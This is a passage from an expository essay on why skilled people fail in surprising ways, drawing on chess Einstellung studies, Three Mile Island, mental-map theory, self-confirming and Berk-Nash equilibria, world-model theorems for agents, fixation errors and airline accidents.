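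Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked more players and varied how good the familiar move was. They gave 17 experts and 17 novices up to three minutes to choose a move in each of twelve positions. Eight positions were fillers, and the other four contained a move that resembled a well-known checkmate but didn't lead to one, along with a better move elsewhere on the board. The familiar move was still quite good in one of these four positions and a blunder in the other three.

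Experts looked at the familiar move's corner of the board after about 0.4 seconds on average, and novices after 0.7. When the familiar move was quite good, eight experts and eight novices chose it. These players kept looking at that corner throughout, while the nine experts who found the best move gradually looked elsewhere. When the familiar move was a blunder, no experts and only a minority of novices chose it.

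A novice can avoid the familiar move and still miss the best one, so equal numbers don't mean that experts and novices were equally prone to the effect. Two of the eight experts who chose the familiar move thought it was checkmate. They had mistaken the position for one they knew, rather than settling for a good move.

Sheridan and Reingold suggest that a blunder gives players feedback that the familiar idea won't work, so they keep searching, while a fairly good move gives them no such feedback. This is plausible, but it rests on comparing three positions with one, which may have been unusual. They also point out that the share of time spent looking at a region is an imperfect measure, because experts who had found the best move often looked back briefly at the familiar corner, apparently to work out how their plan would affect the pieces there.

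Players can miss the right move even when the familiar one is bad. In one of the four later problems that Bilalić and colleagues used, the familiar move led to a forced loss, and that problem had the lowest scores of the four. Only 13 per cent of candidate masters found the right move, and a quarter of the strongest group missed it. The danger was presumably harder to see than in Sheridan and Reingold's positions. Success seems to depend on whether a player can see that the familiar move is bad before playing it.

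Radiologists may have a similar problem. Once they have found one abnormality in an image, they often miss others that they would notice if each appeared alone. Bilalić and McLeod attribute this and many other biases to the Einstellung effect, but Sheridan and Reingold note that the causes of the misses are still in dispute.

### Why the strongest players escape

In these experiments, the effect became weaker as players became stronger, so Bilalić and colleagues conclude that experience does nearly the opposite of making people rigid. In the first problem, a drop of 100 rating points cut the odds of finding the shorter mate by a factor of 3.67. In the four later problems, the same drop cut the odds of finding the best move by a factor of 1.82.

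Stronger players were more likely to see the best move immediately. The top group did so in 50 per cent of cases, the masters in 25 per cent and the candidate masters in 9 per cent. Stronger players were also more likely to find the best move later if they missed it at first. Excluding a problem in which nobody saw it immediately, the top group found it later in 11 of 12 cases, the masters in 13 of 24 and the candidate masters in 11 of 32.

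The researchers explain this by the very large number of patterns, in fine variations, that a master has stored in memory. They say a stronger player can tell apart positions that look alike to a weaker one. The small difference on the board brings another idea to mind, so the player doesn't need willpower to resist habit.

However, even the best players can make this mistake. In one of the later experiments, twelve specialists in a particular opening saw three positions. A standard plan worked in the first. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square and the plan failed, as all of them knew. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but other changes made the plan work again. Everyone solved the first two positions, but only four of the five grandmasters and none of the seven other players solved the third. Most of those who failed had thought of the right plan and rejected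 it.

These players had learned an exception to a rule, which then became a strong but wrong rule itself. Similarly, in Saariluoma's work, ten of his twelve players missed two short checkmates after practising the smothered mate. When they had practised one of the short mates, they found it but still missed the other. Teaching people about the exception they missed last time may therefore leave them prone to missing the next one.

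The effect also depends on how hard the better solution is for the player. The experimenters included a fifth, easier problem, and every candidate master found the best move despite the familiar one. All the average players could solve it with the familiar move removed, but fewer than half could when it was present. Bilalić and McLeod say that even grandmasters failed when the problem was tricky enough. Greater skill seems to raise the difficulty at which people get stuck without removing the effect.

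These results give little support to the idea that stronger players go wrong in the "skill-anomalous" endings because of a learned rule. Bilalić and colleagues gave their first problem to players below candidate master, and all of them missed the shorter mate. In none of the experiments did players do better because they knew less, though the explanation may still be right for the endings, which were different positions.

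The grandmasters' advantage probably also depends on having seen the rarer pattern before. The three-move mate was unfamiliar but not new to chess. No pharmacist had seen the liquid at double strength before the maker changed it, so a pharmacist with forty years' experience would have had no more practice with the new bottle than one with twenty.

### Whether experts are rigid

Three other studies seem to show that experts are worse than beginners at adapting. Frensch and Sternberg changed the rules of bridge and found that deep changes gave experts more trouble than they gave novices. Hecht and Proffitt asked people to judge the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container, and waitresses and bartenders were less accurate than people who had served fewer drinks. Wiley gave people a word-association test in which some items misleadingly suggested baseball terms, and people who knew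 more about baseball did worse on those items.

Bilalić and colleagues reject all three studies as evidence that experts are rigid, because each tested people outside the field in which they were expert. Bridge with new rules is a different game, though the experts still beat the novices at it. Bartenders are experts at carrying drinks without spilling them, not at judging angles, and knowing about baseball doesn't make anyone an expert at word puzzles. A more carefully controlled version of the bartender study also found that people who handled liquids more often did better, the reverse of the original result.

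The objection holds for the bartenders and the baseball fans. The bridge study is harder to dismiss, because the same objection would excuse any expert who fails to adapt to a change, much as the pharmacist's defender excused her. The bridge players knew that the rules had changed, but in most surprising failures nobody tells the expert about the change, so the study may understate the problem.

Stephan Lewandowsky and Kim Kirsner (2000) asked experienced bushfire fighters to predict how a fire would spread. The experts made opposite predictions about the same fire depending on whether it was described as a wildfire or as a back burn, which firefighters light on purpose to use up the fuel in a fire's path. The two predictions can't both be right, because a fire's spread depends on physical conditions, not on who lit it.

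In what Lewandowsky and Kirsner call "knowledge partitioning", people keep what they know in separate parcels, which may contradict each other, and the context determines which parcel they use. A pharmacist, for example, might check the concentration of every new product but never think to check one she has stocked for years. She knows that concentrations vary, but she doesn't apply this knowledge to a bottle that looks familiar.

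Bilalić and colleagues compare these firefighters with their ordinary chess experts, who could also solve a problem in one context but not in another. They also report that one senior firefighter correctly answered the problem that had confused all the others, much as the grandmasters had. One person is weak evidence for a rule about seniority. The chess researchers moved a piece on the board, whereas only the description of the fire changed, so the firefighters' result is more troubling for anyone who relies on expert predictions.

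### Three Mile Island

Bilalić and colleagues cite Reason's view that many real accidents happen when experienced operators, such as those in nuclear power stations, get stuck in well-practised routines. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is a good example, although the operators' instruments and training also contributed a great deal.

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to let off pressure in the cooling system. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped. The control panel light was misleading because it went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it had closed.

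The valve was on top of the pressurizer, a tank that normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it. Operators use the steam to control the pressure of the whole system. Their training stressed not letting the tank fill with water, because they would then lose that control. They had no gauge for the water level around the reactor core, so they judged how much water the system held by the level in the pressurizer. This was a sound rule in normal operation.

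That morning the level rose while the system was losing water. As the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed more water up into the pressurizer. Emergency pumps came on automatically after about two minutes and added cooling water. The operators saw the rising level, concluded the system had too much water, and within a few minutes shut off one pump and cut back the flow from another. Part of the core was later left without water, and about half of it melted.

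In Klein's terms, the operators recognised a typical case of too much water from its most important cue, and took the typical action. The falling pressure was a countersign, because too much water should have kept the pressure up. The operators knew something was badly wrong, but they still applied a familiar rule to the one gauge that seemed to make sense. People can therefore misapply a strong rule without believing that the whole situation is routine.

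A neutral observer might well excuse the operators at Three Mile Island, who had practised the rule many times but never the exception. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, reported that their training simulator couldn't reproduce the conditions they faced.

Another crew had already made the same error. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency water. Their reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and they closed off the leak after about 20 minutes, so there was no serious harm. Two cases are limited evidence, but a random error would be unlikely to recur in such a similar form in a second control room.

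## How a wrong mental map can keep succeeding

The rule that misled the operators at Three Mile Island relied on a false picture of the plant, in which a full pressurizer meant a full cooling system. Psychologists use the terms "mental map" and "mental model" for a person's picture of how a situation works and what will follow from each action. The operators' map led them to the right answer on every ordinary day, so if it caused the failure, it had also produced the good record before it.

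### Tolman, Craik and Johnson-Laird

In 1946 the American psychologist Edward Tolman and two colleagues trained rats to cross a round table, enter an alley on the far side and follow several turns to a box of food. Then they blocked the alley and opened 18 straight paths that fanned out from the table. A rat that had only memorised a chain of movements should have tried the paths next to the old alley. Instead, about 36 per cent of the rats took the path that led almost directly to where the food had been. If the rats had chosen at random, about 6 per cent would have taken that path.

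Tolman concluded that the rats had learned where the food was, and in 1948 he called this kind of knowledge a cognitive map. He thought maps could be narrow, covering little more than one route, or broad enough to help when the route changed.

The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* criticises psychology textbooks for leaving out the follow-up studies, whose results are complicated, and reports that some researchers want to abandon the idea that mammals form such maps. One difficulty is that a lamp stood near the food, so the rats could have run towards the light without using a map. Historians also disagree about what Tolman meant. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that people badly distort the 1948 article when they read it as the moment Tolman gave up behaviourism for a psychology of inner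 representations.

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the British psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a small-scale model of the world in their heads and try out actions on it before they try them in reality. He thought they translate a situation into symbols, work on the symbols, and translate the result back into a prediction. Craik compared this with Lord Kelvin's tide-predicting machine, whose pulleys look nothing like the sea but combine the same rhythms. He had no experiments to show that people think this way, and argued instead that a machine can do it and that people do foresee results.

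The tide machine also shows that a model can be useful but incomplete. It represents the pull of the moon and sun but not the weather, so a harbour master could rely on it for years until a storm surge flooded his quay.

Philip Johnson-Laird turned Craik's suggestion into a theory of reasoning in *Mental Models* (1983). He claimed that people reason by imagining the possibilities that the premises allow, and that they find a problem harder when it requires them to keep more possibilities in mind. His later experiments tested which errors they would make. In one type of problem, only one of these three statements about a hand of cards is true:

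- There is a king or an ace, or both.
- There is a queen or an ace, or both.
- There is a jack or a ten, or both.

In one problem, people are told that only one of several statements about a hand of cards is true, then asked whether the hand could contain an ace. Nearly everyone says yes. But an ace would make the first two statements true, so the hand can't contain one. Johnson-Laird argues that people picture what makes each statement true and leave out what must then be false, which saves effort and gives the right answer to most problems. His theory predicted these errors before anyone tested for them, and that is better evidence for inner models than an explanation devised after an error.

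### The street that isn't there

Suppose a driver has a map of her town that shows 40 streets, and her route to work uses six of them. The map also shows Mill Lane, a side street that joins the main road to the ring road, but Mill Lane does not exist. She drives to work 250 times without trouble. Then the main road closes, and she confidently drives to where the map shows Mill Lane and finds a brick wall.

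Her 250 trips gave her no evidence about Mill Lane, because each was equally likely to succeed whether or not the street existed. If she began 99 per cent sure that it existed, she should still have been 99 per cent sure on the last morning. She had tested six streets 250 times each and the other 34 not at all. But the trips are easy to mistake for 250 tests of the whole map, just as Russell's chicken might have taken its breakfasts as evidence of the farmer's plans.

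A false street often survives this long. If the main road closes on one day in 250, the chance of 250 trips without a closure is 0.996^250, or about 37 per cent. More than a third of the drivers with this map would therefore have a perfect record after 250 trips.

The map explanation makes different predictions from two other explanations of how she gets to work.

| What the driver has | Usual trips | When the main road closes | Other drivers like her |
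|---|---|---|---|
| A map with a false street | No trouble | Goes straight to Mill Lane | Go to Mill Lane too, if they have the same map |
| A memorised list of turns | No trouble | Stops and looks for help | Try different things |
| A correct map and occasional lapses | A wrong turn now and then | Usually finds a real detour | Take different wrong turns |

Closing the road tests the driver as Tolman tested his rats when he blocked the alley. On ordinary days, nobody could tell whether she was following a mental map or a list of turns. Habit can't explain why she now heads for Mill Lane, because she has never done that before.

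The last column matters to anyone who wants a second opinion, because a colleague with the same map will also say that Mill Lane is the best detour, just as a duplicate of the patterned agent would repeat its errors. Since copies repeat errors, some mapmakers have deliberately added a false street to catch copyists. Two surveyors working independently are very unlikely to invent the same street, so a rival map that includes it is probably a copy.

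The pharmacist's mental map was correct when she learned it and only later went out of date, whereas the driver's was wrong from the start.

### Beliefs that nobody puts to the test

Before the road closed, the driver was in what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define this as a situation in which each player's strategy is the best response to her beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. Her beliefs about what would happen after moves that nobody makes can be false.

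For a single decision-maker, let x* be the action she takes, Q(y | x) the true chance of outcome y after action x, and Q_μ(y | x) the chance she assigns to it under her belief μ. Her situation is self-confirming if

1. x* has the highest expected payoff under Q_μ, and
2. Q_μ(y | x*) = Q(y | x*) for every outcome y.

The second condition applies only to x*. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, players must also be right about how the others would respond to moves that nobody makes. The driver meets both conditions while the main road is open, because that road is her best route and she knows how long it takes.

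In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) imagine two countries that want foreign investment and a multinational company with two units to invest. If a country grants the company a monopoly, each unit is worth 1 to the country and 2 to the company, for a total of 3. If the country insists on competition, each unit is worth 3 to the country and 1 to the company, for a total of 4. An international agency that cares only about the total nevertheless tells both countries to grant monopolies.

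In 10 per cent of periods, one of the two governments refuses to grant a monopoly. The company then puts both units into the other country, and the government that refused gets nothing. The agency's economists find in the records a total of zero for countries without monopolies. Fudenberg and Levine put the average with monopolies at 3.3, though counting each country's results separately gives about 3.2. The economists conclude that the policy works. But if both countries insisted on competition, the company would still invest, since a return of 1 is better than nothing, and each country would produce a total of 4.

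The economists' records are accurate, but they contain no period in which both governments refused. Even if each government had independently refused in 10 per cent of periods, both would have refused in only 1 per cent.

The agency misses a better policy but never finds out, so it never suffers a surprising failure. Fudenberg and Levine contrast this with a false belief that leads someone to try a new action. Their example is a dictator who taxes a peasant's corn. The peasant can eat his seed, which is worth 1 to him, or plant it and grow 4 units. The dictator takes all 4 units in wartime and only 1 in peacetime. If war is as likely as peace, planting leaves the peasant with 1.5 units on average, so he plants, and the dictator collects an average of 2.5.

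An economist then notices that high taxes bring in 4 and low taxes bring in 1, and advises the dictator to tax at the high rate every year. Both figures are correct, but once the peasant knows he will lose the whole crop, he eats his seed and revenue falls to zero. The economist Robert Lucas had warned governments against assuming that a relationship observed under one policy will hold under another. The dictator at least learns from his mistake, because the lost revenue is evidence that the policy was wrong.

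A false map can therefore do harm in two ways. It can keep people from trying something that would have worked, and they may never notice. It can also lead them to try something new that fails, which surprises everyone with the same map. The driver's belief about Mill Lane did no harm until the closure gave her a reason to act on it.

She could have checked the street on a quiet Sunday, but that might not have been worth the time. Suppose a check would have taken five minutes and a wasted detour takes thirty. If she was 99 per cent sure of the street, checking would have saved her 0.3 minutes on average. It can therefore be reasonable to leave some beliefs untested, although in Fudenberg and Levine's account, people who care more about the future run more experiments and so discover more of their false beliefs.

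### When more evidence doesn't correct the map

Experimenting doesn't always correct a wrong mental map. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) studies people who see evidence against their beliefs but still can't reach the truth because it isn't among the possibilities they consider. They learn the best of the wrong answers available to them.

In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player chooses what is best given her belief, and her belief is the closest fit to what she observes among the models she considers possible. For one person, let σ(x) be how often she takes action x, and let θ stand for one of her possible models. The distance between that model and the truth is

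K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) Σ Q(y | x) ln [Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x)]

where the first sum is over actions and the second over outcomes. K is zero if the model predicts correctly the results of every action she takes, and it grows as the predictions get worse. The two conditions for equilibrium are

1. every action she takes is optimal given her belief, and
2. her belief includes only models that make K(σ, θ) as small as possible.

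Because K is weighted by σ(x), actions she never takes don't affect it. The concept therefore includes self-confirming equilibrium as a special case, in which the truth is among her models but her own actions don't reveal it.

Esponda and Pouzo analyze a monopolist who can charge either 2 or 10 for her product. She sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one. She correctly believes that sales equal a − b × price, plus random variation. But she is sure that a lies between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5, when the true values are 42 and 4.

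If she always charges 2, the values a = 40 and b = 3 fit her sales perfectly, since 40 − 6 = 34. But they also predict sales of 10 units at the high price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so she tries it. She sells only 2 units and revises her estimates. If she always charged 10, the values that fit her sales would make the low price look better. In the only equilibrium, she charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other, and believes that a = 40 and b = 3⅓.

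| Price | True average sales | True average revenue | Sales she expects | Revenue she expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 68 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 6.7 | 66.7 |

She thinks both prices are equally good, though one earns more than three times as much as the other. She tries the high price once in 36 periods, does badly and attributes the result to chance. More data won't correct her belief, because the right values lie outside the range she considers. Nobody looking at her accounts would be alarmed either, because her average revenue is only 2 per cent below the best possible.

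A false map sometimes does no harm. In another of their examples, a worker pays a progressive tax but believes that every extra pound is taxed at the same rate. Suppose the tax on an income of z thousand pounds is z²/200 thousand pounds, and the effort of earning that income is as bad for her as losing the same amount again. Her best choice is to earn £50,000, where she pays £12,500 in tax and would pay 50p on an extra pound. She correctly learns the 50p rate from small changes in her income, so she works exactly the right amount.

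Then she considers a job that pays 100,000. Based on her map, she expects the extra 50,000 to be taxed at 50 per cent, for a total bill of 37,500. The real bill would be 50,000. Years of excellent decisions about overtime had not exposed the error, because they only required her to know the tax rate near her usual income.

Esponda and Pouzo also use the example of the flight instructors who mistook regression to the mean for an effect of praise and criticism. An instructor who believes that criticism works has a reason to criticise some good performances too. The trainees he criticises still improve on average, which seems to confirm his belief. An instructor who didn't mind being unfair would end up criticising everyone.

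### Learning only what you notice

People can also fail to learn from evidence they already have because they don't look at the part that matters. In models by the economist Joshua Schwartzstein, people pay attention only to the variables they think are important. Someone who thinks a variable is unimportant doesn't record it, so she can't learn from experience that she was wrong.

Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the size of her seedlings affects her harvest. Learning the best size would be worth $100 to her if size matters, and recording sizes would take $10 worth of effort. The expected benefit is only $5, so she doesn't record them. After thirty harvests she still thinks the chance is 5 per cent. She could have learned the answer from any of those harvests, but she never compared the large seedlings with the small ones.

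Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, in *Learning Through Noticing*, tested the theory on seaweed farmers, who grow their crop from cut pieces called pods. The trial covered 232 farmers in Bali, Indonesia, according to *The Impact of Information Provision on Farmer Decision Making in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that tests anti-poverty programmes. Many of the farmers were very experienced and saw the results of their choices at each harvest. But a survey showed that they paid no attention to pod size, and trials suggested that the sizes they chose were particularly far from the best.

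Hanna and colleagues found that farmers with access to the trial data changed their methods only after the researchers gave them summaries that pointed out the relationship they had overlooked. The theory predicts this result, and a lack of data doesn't easily explain it. But the farmers may also have trusted the summaries because experts wrote them, so failing to notice the relationship may not have been the only obstacle.

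Failing to notice something does not always lead to a surprising failure. The seaweed farmers earned less than they could have, year after year. They would have been surprised only if pods of the usual size had suddenly stopped growing well. They could then have checked the water, the weather and the spacing of the lines without finding the cause.

### The good regulator theorem

We have assumed so far that skilled people have mental maps. In 1970, Roger Conant and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby seemed to prove that they must, in a paper titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." A regulator is anything that acts to keep a result steady, such as a thermostat.

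Conant and Ashby measured a regulator's success by the entropy of the results, which is low when they vary little. For the temperature of a room, the entropy is zero if it is always 20 degrees, and 2 bits if it is equally likely to be any of four values. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state of the system with the same action.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, say it takes some imagination to get from this result to the paper's title, because the rule h could be trivial. If a building is so well insulated that a constant heater setting keeps it at 20 degrees in any weather, a heater with no thermostat is a perfect regulator. It satisfies the theorem because it responds to each kind of weather the same way every time, but nobody would say it contains a model of the weather. Low entropy also doesn't mean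 the outcome is good, since a room that is always at 5 degrees has zero entropy too.

A thermostat that turns up the heat in cold weather follows a rule that reflects something about the building. But the rule can't be used to predict what would happen if somebody opened a window, and Craik's small-scale model was meant to make such predictions.

People also use "model" in different senses. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that AI researchers use "world model" for anything from a predictor of an action's effects to a video generator. We have to say which kind of model we mean before asking whether skill requires one.

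### What a general agent must have learned

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define a world model as an approximation of the probabilities that a given action in a given state will lead to each possible next state. They prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned one, however it was trained.

In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose an action has an unknown chance P of leading to a particular result. The agent must aim either for at most r such results in 100 attempts, or for more than r. If r is low, a good agent aims for more than r. As r rises, it eventually switches to aiming for at most r. If it switches at r = 70, then P must be about 0.7, because the two goals are about equally likely to succeed there. Anyone who watches enough of these choices can work out the probabilities without looking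 inside the agent.

An imperfect agent gives a rougher estimate. Let n be the number of steps in the longest goals it can handle, and let δ be its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The error in the estimate of P is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, with n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when P = 0.5. When P = 0.01, the limit falls to about 0.02, but that is twice the probability itself, so the agent could perform this well while treating the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited skill or foresight need not learn about rare events. The theorem therefore allows a skilled agent to have a map that is wrong about them.

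The formula doesn't rule out the driver's mistake about Mill Lane, because it applies only to agents that can achieve every goal up to a certain length, or at least the set of goals used in the proof. For those agents, it allows no error when P = 0, and the chance of getting through a street that doesn't exist is zero. An agent that had to reach the ring road by way of Mill Lane would already have failed. The driver had a perfect record at only one goal, getting to work, which never required her to know about the street.

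Richens and colleagues also tested agents that broke the researchers' assumptions, in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover a model with a low average error, as long as the agent did well on average at long tasks. An agent can therefore have a mostly accurate map and still always fail at some goals.

The theorem also assumes that the world is finite, that its rules never change, and that the agent can observe all of it and get from any state to any other. A manufacturer that changes a medicine breaks the assumption of fixed rules. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses that information to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't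 observe everything and to less general agents.

Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem is that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in the world must have learned a model of what causes what. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

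Her choices can again reveal what she knows. Suppose she gives a drug only when the chance that a patient has a disease is above 50 per cent. Someone tells her that each patient may already have been cured, and gradually raises the chance of this. If she stops giving the drug when that chance reaches 37.5 per cent, she must have thought that 80 per cent of the patients had the disease to begin with, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5.

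This theorem requires the agent to do well after every change of a certain kind to any variable in the environment. It covers only decisions that don't alter the environment, such as diagnoses, though Richens and Everitt expect it could be extended. If the agent performs slightly worse than the best possible, the model it must have learned is slightly less accurate and may leave out weak causes.

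In the simplest form of the problem, the agent also knows what has changed. The pharmacist might have solved that version easily. If somebody had told her the new concentration, she would have divided by 40 and dispensed the right dose. She knew how concentration affects a dose, but she didn't know that the concentration had changed.

### Skill without a map

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an intelligent agent doesn't need an internal model because the world is its own best model. The agent can keep looking at what is in front of it and respond.

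The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's favourite example is a fielder catching a high ball. She could in theory calculate its path from its speed, angle and spin, along with the wind. But she can also reach the place where it lands without knowing in advance where that is, by fixing her eyes on the ball and running at whatever speed keeps the angle of her gaze constant.

Richens and colleagues' argument against Brooks applies to agents that can handle many different goals over many steps. For goals that must be achieved in a single step, they prove that an agent can be perfect without having learned the probabilities in a world model, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is. They also cite evidence that some AI systems trained without an explicit model develop one anyway.

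Simple rules can also produce patterned failures. A fielder who watches only the ball may run into a wall whenever the ball goes near the edge of the ground. Luchins's participants kept using a method that no longer worked, which did not require a false belief about water. A failure that recurs in particular situations therefore does not by itself show that someone has a false map.

When people have to do something new, a rule leads them to repeat an action that worked before, but a mental map can lead them to one they have never tried. The driver is a clear case of a false map because he or she did something new. The pharmacist and the Three Mile Island operators did what they had often done, so either a map or a rule could explain their errors.

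### A map for every failure

We can always explain a failure by supposing that the person had a false map. If a driver turns into a field one day and a pond the next, we can say she had a false belief about each place. Richens and colleagues make a related point about a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage for inferring a person's beliefs and desires from her choices. They say it might be possible to assign a world model even to an agent that chooses at random, though such an agent needs no model.

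The objection is valid for explanations that people construct one failure at a time. Suppose someone makes ten choices between left and right. There are 1,024 possible sequences, and an analyst who can invent a new belief for each choice can explain any of them. But if the analyst writes down one belief beforehand and it correctly predicts all ten choices, a random chooser would have had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching that prediction.

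Berk–Nash equilibrium has the same weakness and remedy. Economists can explain almost any behaviour with it if they are free to choose which possibilities a person fails to consider. But once they have chosen, the theory makes definite predictions, such as that the monopolist will charge the high price in one period out of 36.

Researchers can also look for errors in a mental map before they cause a failure. They could ask the driver to draw the town and see whether she includes Mill Lane. Richens and colleagues show that their method can recover an agent's picture of the world, including its errors, assuming the agent acts consistently with that picture. The agent would have to make many choices between different goals, which is easier to arrange with a computer program than with a pharmacist.

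A single question might be enough to tell whether the pharmacist's mistake came from a false belief or a habit. Before she picked up the new bottle, someone could have asked her to tell a trainee how strong the liquid was. Telling a trainee the strength isn't part of her routine for filling a prescription, so if she had said 20 mg per millilitre, she would have been passing on a false belief. If she had said she would have to look at the label, her mistake at the counter was probably a habit.

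## Why skilled people keep to a wrong map, and whom the failure surprises

The pharmacist's only warning was one figure in small print. Other people get far more warning but still hold to a wrong picture of their situation for hours or even weeks as evidence against it keeps arriving.

### Fixation

The psychologists Véronique De Keyser and David Woods studied operators in places such as nuclear plants and steel mills who held on to a wrong diagnosis during real and simulated emergencies. They called this a fixation error. Woods and Cook explain that the first diagnosis is usually reasonable, because it fits the little evidence available at the start. The error is keeping it after cues arrive that could have prompted a revision. If the operator never learned what those cues mean, the failure is due to inexperience rather than fixation.

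Woods and colleagues describe the three patterns of behaviour that De Keyser and Woods observed.

- *"Everything but that."* The operators jump between many explanations and never consider the right one.
- *"This and nothing else."* They stick to one strategy, repeating the same action or rechecking the same readings, even though they can see it isn't working.
- *"Everything is OK."* They see several signs of trouble and find a reason to discount each one.

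"Garden-path" problems make fixation likely because strong early cues suggest a plausible wrong answer, while weaker, later cues suggest the right one. People get these problems wrong by using a method that works on most others.

Telling people to revise their views more readily wouldn't necessarily help. Control rooms produce many false alarms, and an operator who responds to all of them can't form a coherent picture. Dörner called this failure, the opposite of fixation, "thematic vagabonding". Woods and colleagues add that someone has to decide which cue should have changed the operators' minds, which is dangerously easy in hindsight. The best-supported remedy is to bring in someone with a fresh view, which is what usually broke the fixation in the cases Woods and colleagues review.

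### How the view decides what counts as evidence

*Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004) describes an experienced nurse supervising a trainee in a newborn unit. Walking past an incubator, the nurse noticed that a baby's skin was mottled and its colour was off. The chart showed that its temperature had dropped over four readings, and a small puncture in its heel was still bleeding. She fetched a doctor at once, because the baby was developing sepsis, a dangerous infection. The trainee had also noticed the falling temperature, but thought the baby was cold and turned up the heat.

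The management researcher David Cowan had earlier proposed that small discrepancies accumulate until they pass a threshold and people realise they have a problem. Klein and colleagues object that somebody must first recognise something as a discrepancy. The trainee could presumably see mottled skin as well as her supervisor, but she lacked the idea of a baby with sepsis, which would have let her see the skin and the temperature as signs of the same problem.

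They explain this with Klein's "data/frame" account of how people make sense of events. A frame is a story or outline that explains the data, much like a mental map of one situation. People build a frame from the data, but the frame also determines what they notice and count as data. When something doesn't fit, they may question the frame, compare it with others or replace it, but they may also keep it by explaining the misfit away.

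Experience helps people notice evidence that doesn't fit, but it also gives them more ways to explain it away. Klein and colleagues suggest that each explanation makes the next one easier, so that people become more committed to a wrong frame until it suddenly collapses. According to Cowan's theory, a run of minor anomalies should make people quicker to accept conclusive evidence, but Klein and colleagues predict that it makes them slower. They hadn't tested this prediction. They formed their hypotheses by reviewing more than 1,000 incidents, mostly from earlier interviews, and they say that people's memories of such incidents may be distorted.

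One of their cases shows why explaining evidence away isn't always a mistake. A large newborn was pale, sweating and shaking, and a nurse suspected low blood sugar. The test strip gave a reading between 45 and 90, and only readings below 45 were critical. She decided that the strip was faulty or she had used it wrongly, and repeated the test several times without believing the results. A laboratory test then gave a reading of 25.

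Her behaviour looked like fixation until the laboratory result came back. She held to one view, repeated the same check and dismissed its results. But she also asked for a better test, which could have proved her wrong. Failing to look for such a test is probably a better sign of fixation than the amount of evidence someone rejects, and an observer can see it without knowing the right answer.

### Nineteen airline accidents

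In *The Limits of Expertise* (2006), Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos reviewed the official reports on the 19 US airline accidents from 1991 to 2000 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. They thought nobody could be certain why a particular crew had erred, so for each accident they asked why any airline crew in the same situation, knowing only what this crew knew, might be vulnerable to error.

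They sorted the errors into six overlapping clusters. *Factors in Vulnerability* (AeroSafety World, 2007), a review of their book, lists the clusters in nearly these terms.

1. Slips and oversights in well-practised tasks under normal conditions, such as forgetting to set the flaps for take-off.
2. Poor execution of well-practised procedures under challenging conditions, such as forgetting to arm the spoilers (panels on the wings that help an aircraft to brake) while landing in a storm.
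3. Poor execution, under challenging conditions, of the procedures for faults and emergencies.
4. Inadequate responses to rare situations for which pilots don't train. At New York's JFK airport in 1992, a false stall warning began just after the aircraft left the ground.
5. Judgments in ambiguous situations that turn out to be wrong, such as continuing an approach near thunderstorms.
6. Departures from explicit guidance, such as trying to land when the aircraft is too high and too fast.

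The last cluster includes Southwest Airlines Flight 1455, which landed at Burbank, California, on 5 March 2000. Controllers had brought the aircraft in high and fast. At 1,000 feet, where the airline's procedures required a stable approach, it was more than 50 knots too fast and descending at more than three times the proper rate. Automated warnings to pull up sounded repeatedly. The first officer could see that they were outside the limits but said nothing, because the captain was plainly trying to correct the problem. They touched down at 182 knots, more than 40 above the target speed, ran off the end of the runway and stopped near a service station. Two passengers were seriously hurt. The captain said afterwards that he had not realized the aircraft was so fast.

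Benjamin Berman and Key Dismukes, writing for the Flight Safety Foundation in 2006, blame "plan continuation bias", a tendency to continue with a plan after circumstances have changed. They found it in at least nine of the 19 accidents. It seems to grow stronger near the end of a task, when a landing is only a minute away. Abandoning the approach is certain to use more time and fuel, whereas continuing carries only a very small risk of disaster, and people tend to prefer the small risk. Above all, continuing has always worked before. Berman and Dismukes think pilots learn from each successful landing after a bad approach to take slightly greater chances, without noticing.

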